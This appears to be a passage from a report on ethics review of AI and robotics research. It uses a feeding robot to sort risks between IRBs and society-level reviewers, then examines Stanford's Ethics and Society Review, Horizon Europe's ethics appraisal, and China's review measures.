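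Research prototypes also keep changing. Nanavati and colleagues changed their system twice during a study of six people, raising the joint speed limit by two thirds after the first meal. Padmanabha and colleagues changed theirs before the home visits so that the fork would finish its approach once it was within five centimeters of the mouth, because people had been stopping it by accident when they opened their mouths for the bite. Each change had a sensible purpose, but a safety assessment of the old version may not hold for the new one. The IRB can require the team to report changes in speed, force or stopping behavior before the next volunteer uses the robot.

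No one can determine from a standard whether a particular person swallows well enough to take part, whether a resident felt free to refuse, or whether the knowledge is worth an hour and a half of the participant's day.

### Risks that remain if every volunteer is treated well

If the IRB does its job perfectly, all eight volunteers eat safely and understand what they agreed to. If the arm also works, the remaining risks come from what other people do with it. A university panel like Stanford's or a funder could review those risks, and in either case care workers and disabled people should have a say. *A Community-Centered Design Framework* reports on an inquiry with five potential users and five caregivers in an assisted-living community, and on interviews with 15 experts. It argues that developers focus on the robot and the person eating and overlook everyone else for whom a meal matters.

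The home trial gives little reason to think this arm could run a dining room by itself. Carers still prepared food, refilled the plate and moved the laptop out of the way, although one got some laundry done. They also worried about how long the robot took to set up. But a cheaper, faster version could threaten carers' jobs by letting a manager assign one aide to watch four robots. A topic-level reviewer could ask the team to measure the staff time the robot needs as well as the time it saves, and to interview care workers before describing it as a labor-saving device.

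A feeding robot would not necessarily make meals lonelier. One woman told Kashyap and colleagues that when she goes out with friends she often just drinks and takes her food home. A robot might let her eat with them. The community researcher liked the idea of taking a bite, working for half an hour and taking another without making anyone wait. He also ate dinner alongside his carer instead of being fed. A nursing home resident whose only regular conversation is with the aide who feeds them is in a very different position. For any trial in a care home, the reviewer could ask the team to record who sits with people during meals and for how long.

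**Surveillance.** A feeding arm needs a camera that can see the plate and the face, and its software can easily keep a record of every bite. A nurse could use that record to notice that a resident has stopped eating, but a manager could also use it to time the staff. The reviewer could ask the team to process images on the robot, delete them by default, and let residents switch off any recording that the robot does not need. Different sensors can also help. The throat microphone that Padmanabha and colleagues used, for example, does not pick up other people's conversation.

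**Unrepresentative training data.** Padmanabha and colleagues trained their software only on data from people without impairments, whose average age was 26. Both disabled people who later tried it found the timing appropriate, but two people cannot represent everyone with a tremor, involuntary movements or a slow swallow. A system that reads head movements might well misread theirs. This risk falls partly to the IRB, which must find that the selection of subjects is fair. A topic-level reviewer could ask for results by type of impairment before release, and for a plain statement of who has not yet tested the robot.

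**Unequal access.** Nanavati and colleagues put the cost of their system at about $50,000, compared with $8,625 and $6,500 for two commercial feeding robots that can do less. The price is a good reason to ask which parts the team could replace with cheaper ones and whether any insurer is likely to pay, but not to stop the research, since prototypes are nearly always expensive.

**Military and policing uses.** The same paper's funders include the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Office of Naval Research. Methods for planning movements and recognizing objects have many uses, though the funding does not show that anyone wants to weaponize a feeding robot. The reviewer should ask what the project adds to what is already public. The arm finds faces with a technique from 2001, which would give a police force nothing new, but new software for reaching toward a moving person might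 deserve a closer look. The reviewer could ask the team to name its military funders in the consent form and to consider separately whether to publish the most general parts of its code.

For most of these risks, the reviewer has the most influence before the team releases anything. Once a laboratory has published its designs and code for anyone to use, as Nanavati and colleagues did, it has little control over what a care home does with them.

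### The risks in one table

The table sorts the risks of the laboratory lunch by who suffers them and where they come from. "Both" marks an entry where the IRB and a topic-level reviewer each do part of the review.

| Risk | Person harmed | Cause | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork or arm injures the face or mouth | Volunteer | Doing the research | IRB, with an engineer's advice |
| Choking | Volunteer | Doing the research | IRB |
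| Fatigue or a missed meal | Volunteer | Doing the research | IRB |
| Embarrassing or identifying video | Volunteer | Doing the research | IRB |
| Pressure from a carer or clinic | Volunteer | Doing the research | IRB |
| Enrollment without capacity to consent | Volunteer | Doing the research | IRB |
| Deception about a hidden operator | Volunteer | Doing the research | IRB |
| Attachment to a social robot | Volunteer now, users later | Both | Both: IRB for the study, topic-level reviewer for the product |
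| Loss of a useful robot | Volunteer now, users later | Study ends, or maker stops support | Both: IRB for the end of the study, topic-level reviewer for long-term support |
| Arm hits an assistant or visitor | Non-subject | Doing the research | Safety office, with the IRB checking |
| Unfair choice of volunteers | People left out now, users whom the robot fails later | Both | Both: IRB for recruitment, topic-level reviewer for performance |
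| Reuse of meal videos to build monitoring software | Volunteer now, care home residents later | Both | Both: IRB for consent and storage, topic-level reviewer for the software |
| Fewer carers | Care workers and residents | Using the results | Topic-level reviewer |
| Loss of company at meals | Residents | Using the results | Topic-level reviewer |
| Surveillance in care homes | Residents, staff and visitors | Using the results | Topic-level reviewer |
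| Unequal access | People who cannot afford the robot | Using the results | Topic-level reviewer |
| Military or policing use | People outside the study | Using the results | Topic-level reviewer |

The risks assigned to both reviewers are the most likely to be mishandled, because each reviewer can assume the other has dealt with them. An IRB may accept a study of healthy students as fair because no participant bears an unreasonable burden. A topic-level reviewer who arrives a year later will find that data collection has ended and there is no money left to collect more training data. The IRB could help by sending its recruitment notes to the topic-level reviewer before the study begins.

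### Changing one fact at a time

If the team tests the arm **only on simulated diners**, nobody can choke or needs to consent. The study has no human subjects unless the team builds the simulated diners from identifiable private data, such as real people's hospital scans. Without human subjects, all the IRB's entries disappear. The topic-level reviewer's entries stay the same, because a care home manager's decisions about the robot don't depend on how the engineers tested it. The problem in the entry on missing bodies may even get worse, because a simulated diner moves only in ways that a programmer has thought of.

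If the participants are students without disabilities, the IRB still reviews the study, and the wearable sensors alone would probably disqualify it from the exemption for benign interventions. The device rules may also apply, because subjects in a device study can be healthy. But students can push the robot's arm away, rarely have trouble swallowing, and will not miss the robot when the study ends. Any pressure to take part is more likely to come from a professor than from a carer.

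There is a good argument for testing the robot with students first. The first person to use the arm in the campus study found that it sometimes came straight back to his face after he had sent it away, and it would have been better to discover this with someone who could move out of the way. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a cautious order in which nine able-bodied people tried the robot before eight people with disabilities did. Its first author had also tested the robot on himself over a long period.

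Students are much less useful for showing that the robot helps. In *A Pivot-Based Kirigami Utensil for Hand-Held and Robot-Assisted Feeding*, students compared a new utensil with a commercial one designed to steady itself. They did better with the commercial one when they held the utensils themselves. As the paper acknowledges, this is unsurprising, because the commercial utensil works much like an ordinary spoon and the students had no trouble using their hands. If a team tests only students, the most important risk in the table becomes that the robot will fail its intended users.

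In a home trial, nearly every risk the IRB reviews grows. The community researcher had a joystick by his face and often a laptop in front of him, and he compared moving the arm among them to "threading a needle." Poor lighting sometimes made the robot lose track of his face. He did not want it approaching his eyes on its own, so he steered the fork himself, and he worked out how to make the arm swing to his mouth when he pressed a single button. No reviewer could have assessed that solution beforehand. A board could ask the team to check such inventions for safety without forbidding them, since control over the meal was much of what he valued.

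Carers also become subjects if the researchers interview them, as Nanavati and colleagues did with everyone's consent. Visitors may appear on video. No university safety office inspects the kitchen. Researchers were present at every meal in that trial, but they want future users to eat without a researcher there. The IRB would then have to ask who will press the emergency stop if the user cannot.

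| Entry | Simulation only | Students without disabilities | Home trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury and choking | None | Lower, unless straps hold them in place | Higher, especially with no researcher there |
| Video | None, unless the team uses real recordings | Similar | Higher: private rooms, carers and visitors |
| Pressure to take part | None | From teachers | From carers and family |
| Loss of a useful robot | None | Almost none | Much higher |
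| Poor performance for some users later | Higher | Higher | Lower, if the users are varied |
| Carers' jobs and company at meals | Unchanged, with no evidence about them | Unchanged, with little evidence | Unchanged, with much better evidence |

The last row is awkward for anyone who wants the topic-level review to happen early. The reviewer can learn most about carers and company from a home trial, but volunteers also run the greatest risks there, and by then the team may have spent years on the design. A reviewer could reasonably look at the project twice, once before the laboratory study, when the robot is still easy to change, and again after the first few people have lived with it.

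## Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is the best-documented American attempt to review what IRBs leave out. Since 2020, researchers seeking certain grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) have had to explain what harm their project might do to society and how they will reduce it. A faculty panel examines the explanation before HAI releases the money.

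Some of the projects resemble the feeding arm. In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, David Magnus, a bioethicist who co-chairs the ESR, described one team's proposal to develop wearable robotic devices. The team had thought carefully about every risk to its volunteers but had not considered what would happen when people wore the devices outside the laboratory, where they could raise privacy problems that never come up in a study.

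### Why the review comes with a grant

The idea grew out of a rejected grant application. Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean at Stanford, remarked in an email about the application that IRBs focus on risks to human subjects rather than to human society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist on the same application, remembered the remark and thought of making a review of social risks a condition of funding. He began working with Margaret Levi, a political scientist with similar aims, and HAI's leaders put them in touch with Magnus. The pilot began in spring 2020. According to Stanford University's *Developing An Ethics Review Board for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021), the ESR was originally planned as an "Ethics Review Board".

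Most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without IRB review, and the long-range effects clause would keep an IRB from counting most social harms anyway. But nearly all researchers need funding, and in *Broadening the Ethical Scope*, Levi, Bernstein and Waeiss (2022) explain why they prefer to tie ethics review to it. Checklists and drop-in advice reach only people who already care enough to use them. A conference can make every author write about ethics, but by then the team has chosen its data and methods and finished the work. Review at the grant application stage comes early enough to change the project, and a team that wants the money cannot skip it.

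### From statement to grant

Suppose the laboratory with the feeding arm applies to HAI for a small grant. The team submits an ESR statement of about one page with its proposal. The statement covers risks to the society where the team expects people to use the arm, to groups within it, and to other societies. Following the prompt, the team considers what happens when a company it does not control copies its work.

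For each risk, the team must state a principle that researchers in its field should follow and say how the project will follow it. The team might write that care homes could use the arm to cut staff, that feeding robots should support carers rather than replace them, and that its robot will therefore need a carer to start each meal. Stanford's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, which contains the panel's instructions, gives a similar example in which better teaching software might put teachers out of work and the researchers promise to make it depend on a teacher's input. Bernstein and colleagues added the requirement for principles and commitments because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

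HAI judges the scientific merit of the proposals first and sends the panel only those it would like to fund. The first panel's members came from nine departments, including anthropology, computer science, medicine and philosophy. At least two members read each proposal, one who knows the broad field and one with a different perspective. Each rates their concern from 1 to 5 and writes comments. The chairs use the scores to pick proposals for the whole panel to discuss. The researchers see only the comments.

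After that meeting, the panel clears some proposals and asks the other teams to respond. The first round of comments is anonymous, and the chairs handle all later correspondence, so professors do not have to criticize their colleagues by name. The exchange lasts one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. The researchers' written replies, which may include new commitments, become addenda to the original statement.

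The panel then makes a recommendation, and HAI makes the final decision. HAI wanted to keep that power when it agreed to the pilot, and its executive leadership also settles any disagreement that the researchers and the panel cannot resolve. But Levi said in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI’s Negative Impact* (2021) that the decisions are "ultimately up to the individual researcher". This is true in the sense that the panel cannot forbid a project, and a team that HAI doesn't fund can look for money elsewhere. However, a team that badly needs the grant has a strong reason to do what the panel asks.

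The process is much better suited to limiting a project's harms than to deciding whether anyone should do it. When the panel first sees a proposal, HAI already wants to fund it, and the applicants have written a page on how they will reduce its harms. A panel member who thinks nobody should build gait-recognition software can say so, but the process encourages the panel to look for a version of the project it can accept.

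### How the ESR differs from an IRB

Bernstein and colleagues compared the two kinds of review point by point:

| | IRB | ESR |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Significant risks to human subjects | Significant risks to societies, groups within them, and the world |
| What researchers cannot do before it finishes | Collect data or pay participants | Receive the grant |
| What they submit | Details of the study's design, including what participants will do and see | The research goal, the people it may affect, the broad design, and the principles and commitments for reducing harm |
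| Timing | Regular deadlines, such as monthly | The funder's grant cycle |
| Possible outcomes | Approval, return with comments, rarely rejection | The same, plus a request for a conversation |
| Later changes | Researchers must amend the protocol if the design changes, and approval expires after a fixed period | The panel looks at the project again each year, through the annual report to the funder |

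The instructions to applicants also divide risks by when they arise. The IRB deals with risks that arise during the research, and the ESR with those that arise once it is complete. Applicants are also told to leave out anything that directly affects participants. The ESR therefore considers both who suffers a harm and where it comes from, and these two criteria do not always assign a harm to the same review. A visitor whom the feeding arm hits is not a participant, but the accident happens during the research, so it fits neither the IRB's category nor the ESR's. The case of the former volunteer who loses a carer after the robot goes on sale probably belongs with the ESR, since the instructions say it is interested in effects on jobs after the research leaves the laboratory.

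Stanford University's description of the ESR is broader than the instructions because it includes field experiments among the ways research can affect society. A political scientist's experiment might change the result of an election while the experiment was still running. Under this description, the panel could also have discussed the AI comments on Reddit and the many people who read them without replying.

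Applicants had trouble telling this review apart from the IRB's. In the first year, 14 of 35 statements for small grants raised matters that belong to an IRB, such as participants' consent or the security of their data. Some of these statements discussed how to keep an assistive robot from hurting people in laboratory user studies. Panelists also raised IRB matters on six proposals. One engineer who had to reply to the panel more than once said the process felt a lot like the IRB's and that the last round seemed like "busy work". A university that sets up a second review risks resentment from researchers who cannot tell the two apart and have to do both.

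### What the panel asked for

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals: six for large grants, which go to teams of several professors, and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked all six large teams and ten of the 35 seed teams (29 percent) to respond to its comments. Three of those ten had to respond more than once. In the end the panel supported all 41 proposals.

Bernstein and colleagues sorted the issues in the seed proposals into 14 themes. The panelists most often raised:

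- harm to particular groups, such as poorer people who cannot afford to use a new system (11 proposals);
- the need to involve the people whom a system would affect in its design and use (8);
- dual use, for instance by a government that wants to watch its citizens (8);
- data or participants that do not represent the people who will use the system (6).

The applicants had different priorities, raising unrepresentative data in 18 statements but harm to particular groups in only seven. Engineers may notice problems with a dataset more readily than later harm to people. Or the difference may arise only because panelists did not repeat what applicants had already covered.

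One of the large grants was for AI tutors, which the team planned to test online and in schools. The panel first worried that schools would use the research to justify replacing teachers. The team had written that it wanted to help teachers do more, and the panel asked what in the design would make that happen. The researchers replied that they would design the system to assume a teacher is in the room with the pupil. The panel also noted that software rewarded for keeping pupils engaged might concentrate on those likely to stay anyway and neglect those at risk of dropping out. The team promised to consult experts on educational equity throughout the project and to test whether the tutor worked for different groups.

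The assumption that a teacher will be present is a good commitment because it affects what the team builds. A school could still leave pupils alone with the tutor, but the software would not be designed for that.

A smaller project made a weaker commitment. Researchers in medicine and electrical engineering wanted to develop a noninvasive way to measure stress at work. They recognized that employers and repressive governments might use such technology to watch people, but said only that they would take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, they described how they would protect their own study's data, which is the IRB's concern. They eventually promised to explain in every paper how their design protected privacy and why this mattered. Other engineers may follow the example, but an employer who wants to monitor stressed workers can ignore it. The panel considered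 the promise, together with its conversations with the team, appropriate to the level of risk.

Researchers on a later, more dangerous project proposed software that predicts how toxic a new chemical will be. While writing their ESR statement, they realized that someone could use it to design poisons. They offered to publicize the proper uses and monitor how people used the software, and the panel encouraged them to do more. Stanford HAI (2024) reports that the researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They voluntarily returned to the ESR, which began to develop a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

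### What the first-year evaluation found

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects, and researchers from 23 projects replied. Between December 2020 and February 2021, interviewers who were not on the ESR's or HAI's faculty also spoke to 16 people from 15 projects.

In the survey, 58 percent of respondents said the ESR had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. *Ethics and society review*, the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2021, gives 95 percent confidence intervals of 37 to 77 percent for influence on the design and 87 to 100 percent for willingness to return. These figures fit a sample of 26 people, of whom 15 reported an influence. The true share could therefore be well below half or above three quarters, and the intervals don't account for the possibility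 that the people who replied were atypical.

The researchers' unanimous willingness to return is more surprising because Bernstein had expected them to complain about red tape. However, 37 percent of those whom the panel had cleared without asking for a response would submit again only if they had to. All those who had gone through further rounds said they would submit again voluntarily, but they were few, since only ten seed projects had further rounds.

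The interviews help clarify what "influenced" meant. Four people named a specific change they had made, and one of them had rethought the main research question. Six were too early in their projects to name a change but expected to make one. Five saw no effect on their design, and the remaining person said the panel might have had an effect if the team had not already collected its data.

Sarah Billington, a civil engineer, described her team's experience to Stanford HAI. The team was designing buildings that sense how their occupants are feeling and adapt to them. The panel feared that an employer could use the sensors to monitor staff, a risk the team had not thought through. The team began to look for new ways to combine and anonymize the data and expanded its research into what occupants want to keep private. It had already been discussing privacy, so the panel was only partly responsible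 for these changes.

The survey cannot show what would have happened without the ESR, because it had no comparison group and Bernstein and colleagues did not measure researchers' attitudes beforehand. A team that reported a change might have made it anyway after talking to colleagues or reading the news. Some applicants said they had chosen this grant program because it included the review, so they were probably more interested in ethics than most. Researchers from 12 of the 35 projects did not answer, and the survey left out the six large projects, although the review panel had asked all six for a response.

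Respondents may also have held back criticism out of politeness. They had just received money from HAI and might want more, and one of the ESR's founders was a dean with authority over some of them. That founder did not analyze the data, which reduces the risk of bias in the analysis but not in the responses.

The panelists' comments are better evidence in one respect, because they do not depend on what researchers say about themselves. For 26 of the 35 seed projects, the panel raised an ethical issue that the applicants had not mentioned. The ESR's own team made this count, and some of the issues may have been trivial, but it is unlikely that all of them were. The panel was less good at suggesting what to do, offering specific ways to reduce harm for only six projects and proposing a collaborator for two. Several researchers complained that the panel had listed concerns without saying how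 serious each one was.

A stronger study would compare reviewed projects with similar unreviewed ones. For example, HAI could choose at random which of the apparently harmless proposals to send to the panel, and a year later ask outsiders to judge all the research plans without knowing which ones the panel had seen. This would show whether the ESR changes what researchers do, but not whether society suffered less harm, which might take ten years to find out.

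### Objections and replies

**The ESR reaches too few projects.** It reviews research that seeks money from participating programs. If the feeding-arm team pays for its work with a military contract or a gift from a robot manufacturer, the panel may never hear of it. The projects that most need review could avoid it this way, and if the panel dislikes a proposal, nothing stops the team from taking it to another funder.

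Bernstein and colleagues also rely on this gap to answer the objection that the ESR threatens academic freedom. They argue that it does not, because researchers can still pursue their work with other money. The answer is reasonable for a single program at a single university, but it gets weaker as more funders adopt the idea. If every funder required an ESR, researchers would have no other source of money, and the panels would have real power over what people may study. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an ESR should publish the principles it applies, although they admit that they do not know how much mitigation should count as enough.

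The ESR panel supported every proposal in its first year, even though at least one member wanted to veto several. The ESR's instructions describe it as "a coach, not a reviewer". A critic could call this ethics washing, in which an institution gets credit for a review that never inconveniences anyone.

Rarely refusing projects does not by itself show that the ESR is ineffective, because IRBs also rarely reject studies and mostly influence them by asking for changes. The ESR also sees projects while they are easy to change, so it should seldom need to refuse one. Stanford HAI wrote in 2024 that when no feasible precaution is enough, the ESR explains to the researchers why it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits and informs the funder, but HAI did not say how often this had happened. Unlike an IRB's refusal, the panel's refusal would not be binding, because HAI could still fund the project.

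Researchers were fairly open to a stricter panel. In the survey, hardly any respondents disagreed that the ESR should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal, and none strongly disagreed. Interviewees were more cautious, particularly the engineers. One feared that funding would come to depend on a score that mixes scientific merit with social good. Another thought that worrying consequences may make a project more important to study. A medical researcher pointed out that an IRB gets into serious trouble if it approves experiments that turn out badly, whereas the ESR would not, and doubted that a panel without that responsibility should have much authority.

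**Researchers' commitments to the ESR may go unchecked.** An IRB can send someone to observe a study and can suspend it if the researchers break the IRB's conditions. Bernstein and colleagues planned for the ESR to review projects again through the annual report to the funder, but in 2021 they were still arranging this with HAI. The rules for HAI's current seed grants suggest that any check is weak. The grants last one year, and the final report is due 30 days after the project ends, when the team has probably spent the money. The published list of what the report must cover includes findings, impact, future plans and publications, but not the commitments to the ESR.

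Defenders can say that a written promise influences researchers even if nobody enforces it. One engineer told the interviewers that the team had spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it did not want the panel to point out an obvious one it had missed. Anyone can check a promise to discuss privacy in every paper by reading the papers, but a promise to consult carers before building a robot is easy to forget, and outsiders would not know. HAI could address this with little effort by asking for one sentence on each commitment in the final report and withholding the last part of the grant until it receives them.

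The ESR panel's members are all Stanford faculty and staff. An IRB must have at least one member from outside the institution, and Bernstein and colleagues called the absence of community members from the ESR's design an obvious limitation. They hoped that a varied group of respected professors would give the panel legitimacy. That may satisfy other professors, but a nurse's aide whose job depends on how care homes use the feeding arm might reasonably want a say.

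### The ESR in 2025 and 2026

By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million in AI research funds. Stanford HAI gave these figures in response to a US National Science Foundation request for advice on research ethics. It also reported that 80 percent of the projects raised a risk of bias, 61 percent a risk of deliberate misuse, and 60 percent a risk of worsening existing inequities. Forty-five percent raised a risk of privacy loss, and 34 percent a risk of errors by the AI system, including hardware malfunctions.

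These percentages describe what worries people about AI research at Stanford, not whether the review reduces the risks. The first-year study still seems to be the only published evaluation of the review's effects. It is more than five years old, and the panel has since changed its forms and guidance in response to feedback from researchers.

Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* and *2026 Seed Grants* both still list the ESR's recommendations among the selection criteria. For the 2026 grants, applicants had to submit a one-page ESR statement with a two-page proposal by August 18, 2026, and HAI expected to award about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each. The criteria have no stated weights, so it is hard to know whether a project must still satisfy the ESR or whether the ESR's view has become one consideration among several, as the engineer feared.

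It is less clear whether larger grants go through the ESR. Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant* offers six to eight teams up to $500,000 each for the first year, and robotics is one of its priorities. Applicants had to discuss "risks and payoffs" in their first letter, but the ESR is not among the selection criteria. Teams invited to submit full proposals have separate requirements, which may include the review. Leaving it out would be a loss, because the panel had questions about every Hoffman-Yee project in the ESR's first year.

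The ESR has also spread a little within Stanford. The Stanford Daily reported in 2023 that researchers outside the grant program had asked the ESR to look at their projects, that it was beginning to expand into other areas of engineering and technology, and that students in a course on designing AI took part in a mock review. The university's hospital system has a separate procedure for AI that it plans to use on patients. According to Magnus, in *AI Governance at Stanford*, an ethics team must assess every proposed system and interview the people it would affect. Because the hospital does this when deciding whether to use a finished system, the assessment could catch problems that nobody foresaw when the research began. A nursing home that buys a feeding robot would usually have no similar procedure.

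The founders wanted other universities to copy the ESR and offered to share their forms, guidance and examples. PRIMR's *Taking Seriously the Downstream Risks of Research* raised the possibility of applying the approach to all research. As of December 2026, however, no other university appears to have publicly adopted it. Stanford HAI named none in 2024, though it had good reason to mention any that had.

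The demand on faculty time is probably part of the explanation. Magnus said the biggest challenge was making the process work for 400 or 4,000 proposals rather than 40, because each one takes the time of at least two professors. Bernstein and colleagues thought that staff or graduate students could sort the proposals first and spare the faculty about half of them, but the faculty would still have to review 2,000 out of 4,000. A university also needs a funder of its own that is willing to delay its grants and let outsiders comment on them. HAI had money to give away and already wanted researchers to think about the effects of AI on society. At a university where nearly all the research money comes from federal agencies and companies, a faculty panel would have little to withhold unless those funders agreed to take part.

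## Rules set by funders, governments and conferences

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review can delay grants only from funders that agree to take part. The European Union can withhold grants from researchers across the continent, and Chinese rules apply to a project whoever funds it. A conference has less influence because its reviewers usually see the work only when it is finished. All of them have had to decide whether the same reviewer should consider both the people in a study and the people its results may affect.

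### Horizon Europe

Applicants to Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research grant program for 2021 to 2027, fill in a table of yes-or-no questions about ethics. The Slovak Academy of Sciences' *Ethics Issues table* (2026) has separate sections on human participants and AI. The section on participants includes questions about children, patients and people who cannot consent. The only question in the AI section is whether the project will develop, deploy or use AI. Applicants who answer yes must say whether this could raise concerns about "human rights and values" and how they will address them. A team that trains a drone's navigation system entirely in simulation has no participants to report but must still complete the AI section.

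In the health and safety section, applicants must say whether any process in the project may harm people, either during the work or through later use of what it produces. The same question covers both kinds of harm and includes the people who carry out the work, so the feeding-arm team could report dangers to a laboratory assistant as well as to future users.

*Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026), a set of briefing slides, counts people as participants if the research recruits, observes or engages them, or if it may influence, manipulate or direct them in any other way. Unlike the Common Rule, this definition does not require the researcher to obtain information about the person, so it would cover the Linux maintainers and probably the people who read the AI comments on Reddit without replying. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021)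 is narrower in one respect. Its section on humans excludes the staff of participating organizations, so it would apparently not cover the employees who worked opposite the robot for the HABIT dataset.

The European Commission's guidance on AI mentions harm to individuals and the environment, as well as significant damage to "social processes and institutions", for example by misinforming the public. Where relevant, applicants must have a risk assessment covering the system's development, its deployment and the period afterward. The long-range effects clause would prevent an IRB from considering most of these effects.

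The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) describes what happens to an application:

1. An applicant who answers yes to any question writes a self-assessment, explaining the issues and how the team will deal with them.
2. Independent experts screen the proposal during or shortly after the scientific evaluation. They may clear it, attach conditions such as the appointment of an outside ethics advisor, or send it for a full assessment.
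3. If the proposal raises serious or complex issues, experts assess it before anyone signs the grant agreement. They can add requirements, which become obligations under the grant.
4. The Commission may check, review or audit the project while it is running.

The guide's examples of serious or complex issues include vulnerable populations, potential misuse, and AI applications in which people and machines cooperate. The feeding arm could easily qualify. At least four outside experts would then assess it, according to Fernandez-Ranada.

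The experts can refuse a project only after a second assessment, which they hold in exceptional cases when they cannot think of requirements that would make the project acceptable. Like Stanford's panel, they are supposed to look first for a version they can approve. Their refusal has more force than the panel's because a proposal without ethics clearance cannot receive the grant, though the team may still do the work with other money.

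Promises to the European Union are also easier to enforce than promises to the Stanford panel. The self-assessment becomes part of the grant agreement, and the European Commission warns applicants that this may create binding obligations. If the feeding-arm team promised to interview care workers, an auditor could ask to see the interviews, though it is unclear how often auditors do this.

The appraisal covers both participants and society, but it does not replace review by the local committee. The University of Ljubljana tells its researchers to also obtain approval from the relevant ethics committee, such as the university's own committee for research on human subjects. The two kinds of review overlap less in Denmark. *Research ethics in Horizon Europe*, from the Technical University of Denmark, explains that Danish ethics committees focus mainly on health research, and that the university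 deals with AI under its rules on good scientific conduct and under privacy law. For a Danish AI team that studies no patients, the funder's experts may be the only outsiders who review the project's ethics.

The Union divides the review of misuse between two groups. Security reviewers consider whether criminals or terrorists could adapt the results. Ethics reviewers consider other misuse, and Fernandez-Ranada gives the example of surveillance technology that could curtail civil liberties. Software that recognizes people by how they walk could go to both groups, since a criminal gang might use it to find a witness and a government might use it to track protesters. The division makes sense if the two groups have different expertise, but each group considers only some of the software's risks.

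### Changes in the European rules in 2026

The questions have changed little. Applicants at the March 2026 briefing still received a link to the Commission's 2021 guide. Two newer European documents discuss AI in research: the third version of guidelines on generative AI (May 2026) and draft guidance on personal data (April 2026). According to *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (2026), neither gives an ethics committee a way to judge whether a proposed AI project meets its expectations.

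The more important change is that the EU has begun to relax its restriction on military research. Horizon Europe projects are supposed to focus exclusively on civil applications, whether or not they involve human participants. The Brussels Times' *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development* reports that the European Innovation Council, which funds start-ups, opened its 2026 program to defense and dual-use technology for the first time. Companies can apply for grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million, and AI and robotics are among the eligible fields. A proposal in a Council of the EU document would allow the next Horizon Europe to support dual-use projects from 2028.

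Under the old rule, an expert reviewing a dual-use robot can object that it is not purely civil. Once the funder invites such projects, the expert has to explain why a particular military use is unacceptable, which is much harder to settle with a table of yes-or-no questions.

### China's general measures

China is the clearest case of review that depends on a project's topic. The *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which the Ministry of Science and Technology issued jointly with nine other bodies, have been in force since December 2023. They require review of research on people, on their data or biological samples, and on laboratory animals. They also require review of work that involves none of these but may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development.

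In China, universities, hospitals and companies that do AI research in ethically sensitive areas must set up a committee. It needs at least seven members, including scientific experts, specialists in fields such as ethics and law, and people from other institutions. An institution without a suitable committee must ask another committee in writing to do the review. A company that tests a chatbot at its own expense can therefore need approval in China when it would need none in the United States.

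The same committee considers risks to both participants and society. When a study has participants, the committee checks recruitment, consent, the handling of personal data and compensation for injuries. For work on algorithms, it checks whether the system is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable, including when it is applied. Every project must have scientific and social value, and its risks must be reasonable relative to its benefits. The measures have no equivalent of the long-range effects clause, so a committee reviewing the feeding arm could consider in one decision both the risk that it cuts a volunteer's lip and the risk that it makes residents' meals lonelier.

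Much of the procedure resembles an IRB's. Two members can review a project of no more than minimal risk, which the ministry defines much as the Common Rule does. If their opinion is negative, the project goes to a full committee meeting. The committee can refuse a project by a two-thirds vote of those present. It normally reviews approved projects at least once a year, and it can suspend or end them.

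Some projects need a second review by experts whom the government convenes. The ministry's list has seven entries. Four concern biology and medicine, including clinical studies of invasive brain-computer interfaces. The other three concern AI and robotics:

- systems that merge people and machines and strongly affect behavior, psychological or emotional states, or health;
- algorithmic models, applications and systems that can mobilize public opinion or guide social awareness;
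- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or personal health.

The institution's own committee must approve a listed project before the second review. A provincial authority or national ministry then appoints at least five experts, none of whom may sit on the committee that approved it. They check whether the committee's opinion followed the rules and was reasonable, given the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science. Approval again requires the agreement of two thirds of the experts. The committee makes the final decision based on their opinion, and then reviews the project at least every six months.

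The list can produce very different results from the Common Rule. If a Chinese university had developed the persuasive AI from the Reddit experiment, the model's ability to move public opinion could have triggered both reviews, even if the researchers had never tested it on anyone. The feeding arm might need a second review if it decides when to put a fork in someone's mouth. If the user starts every bite, the committee could reasonably decide that the arm is not highly autonomous. The committee belongs to the institution that wants to do the research, so it has some reason to interpret the list narrowly.

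Reviewing research by topic protects people only from the dangers that those who choose the topics recognize. The government's list requires a second review for software that could stir up the public but has no entry for surveillance software. A committee could examine gait-recognition software under the general rules on data and fairness, but if it also asked about public order, officials might regard the ability to track protesters as a benefit.

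The measures also apply to international collaborations, which must pass any ethics reviews that each partner's country requires. If a Chinese laboratory and an American one develop a persuasive language model together without human subjects, the Americans may have nothing to submit to an IRB, but the project would still need Chinese review.

### China's measures for AI

In April 2026 China issued separate measures for AI, which took effect immediately. An official explanation from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), describes the 2023 measures as general rules that the new ones adapt to AI. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes a full unofficial translation.

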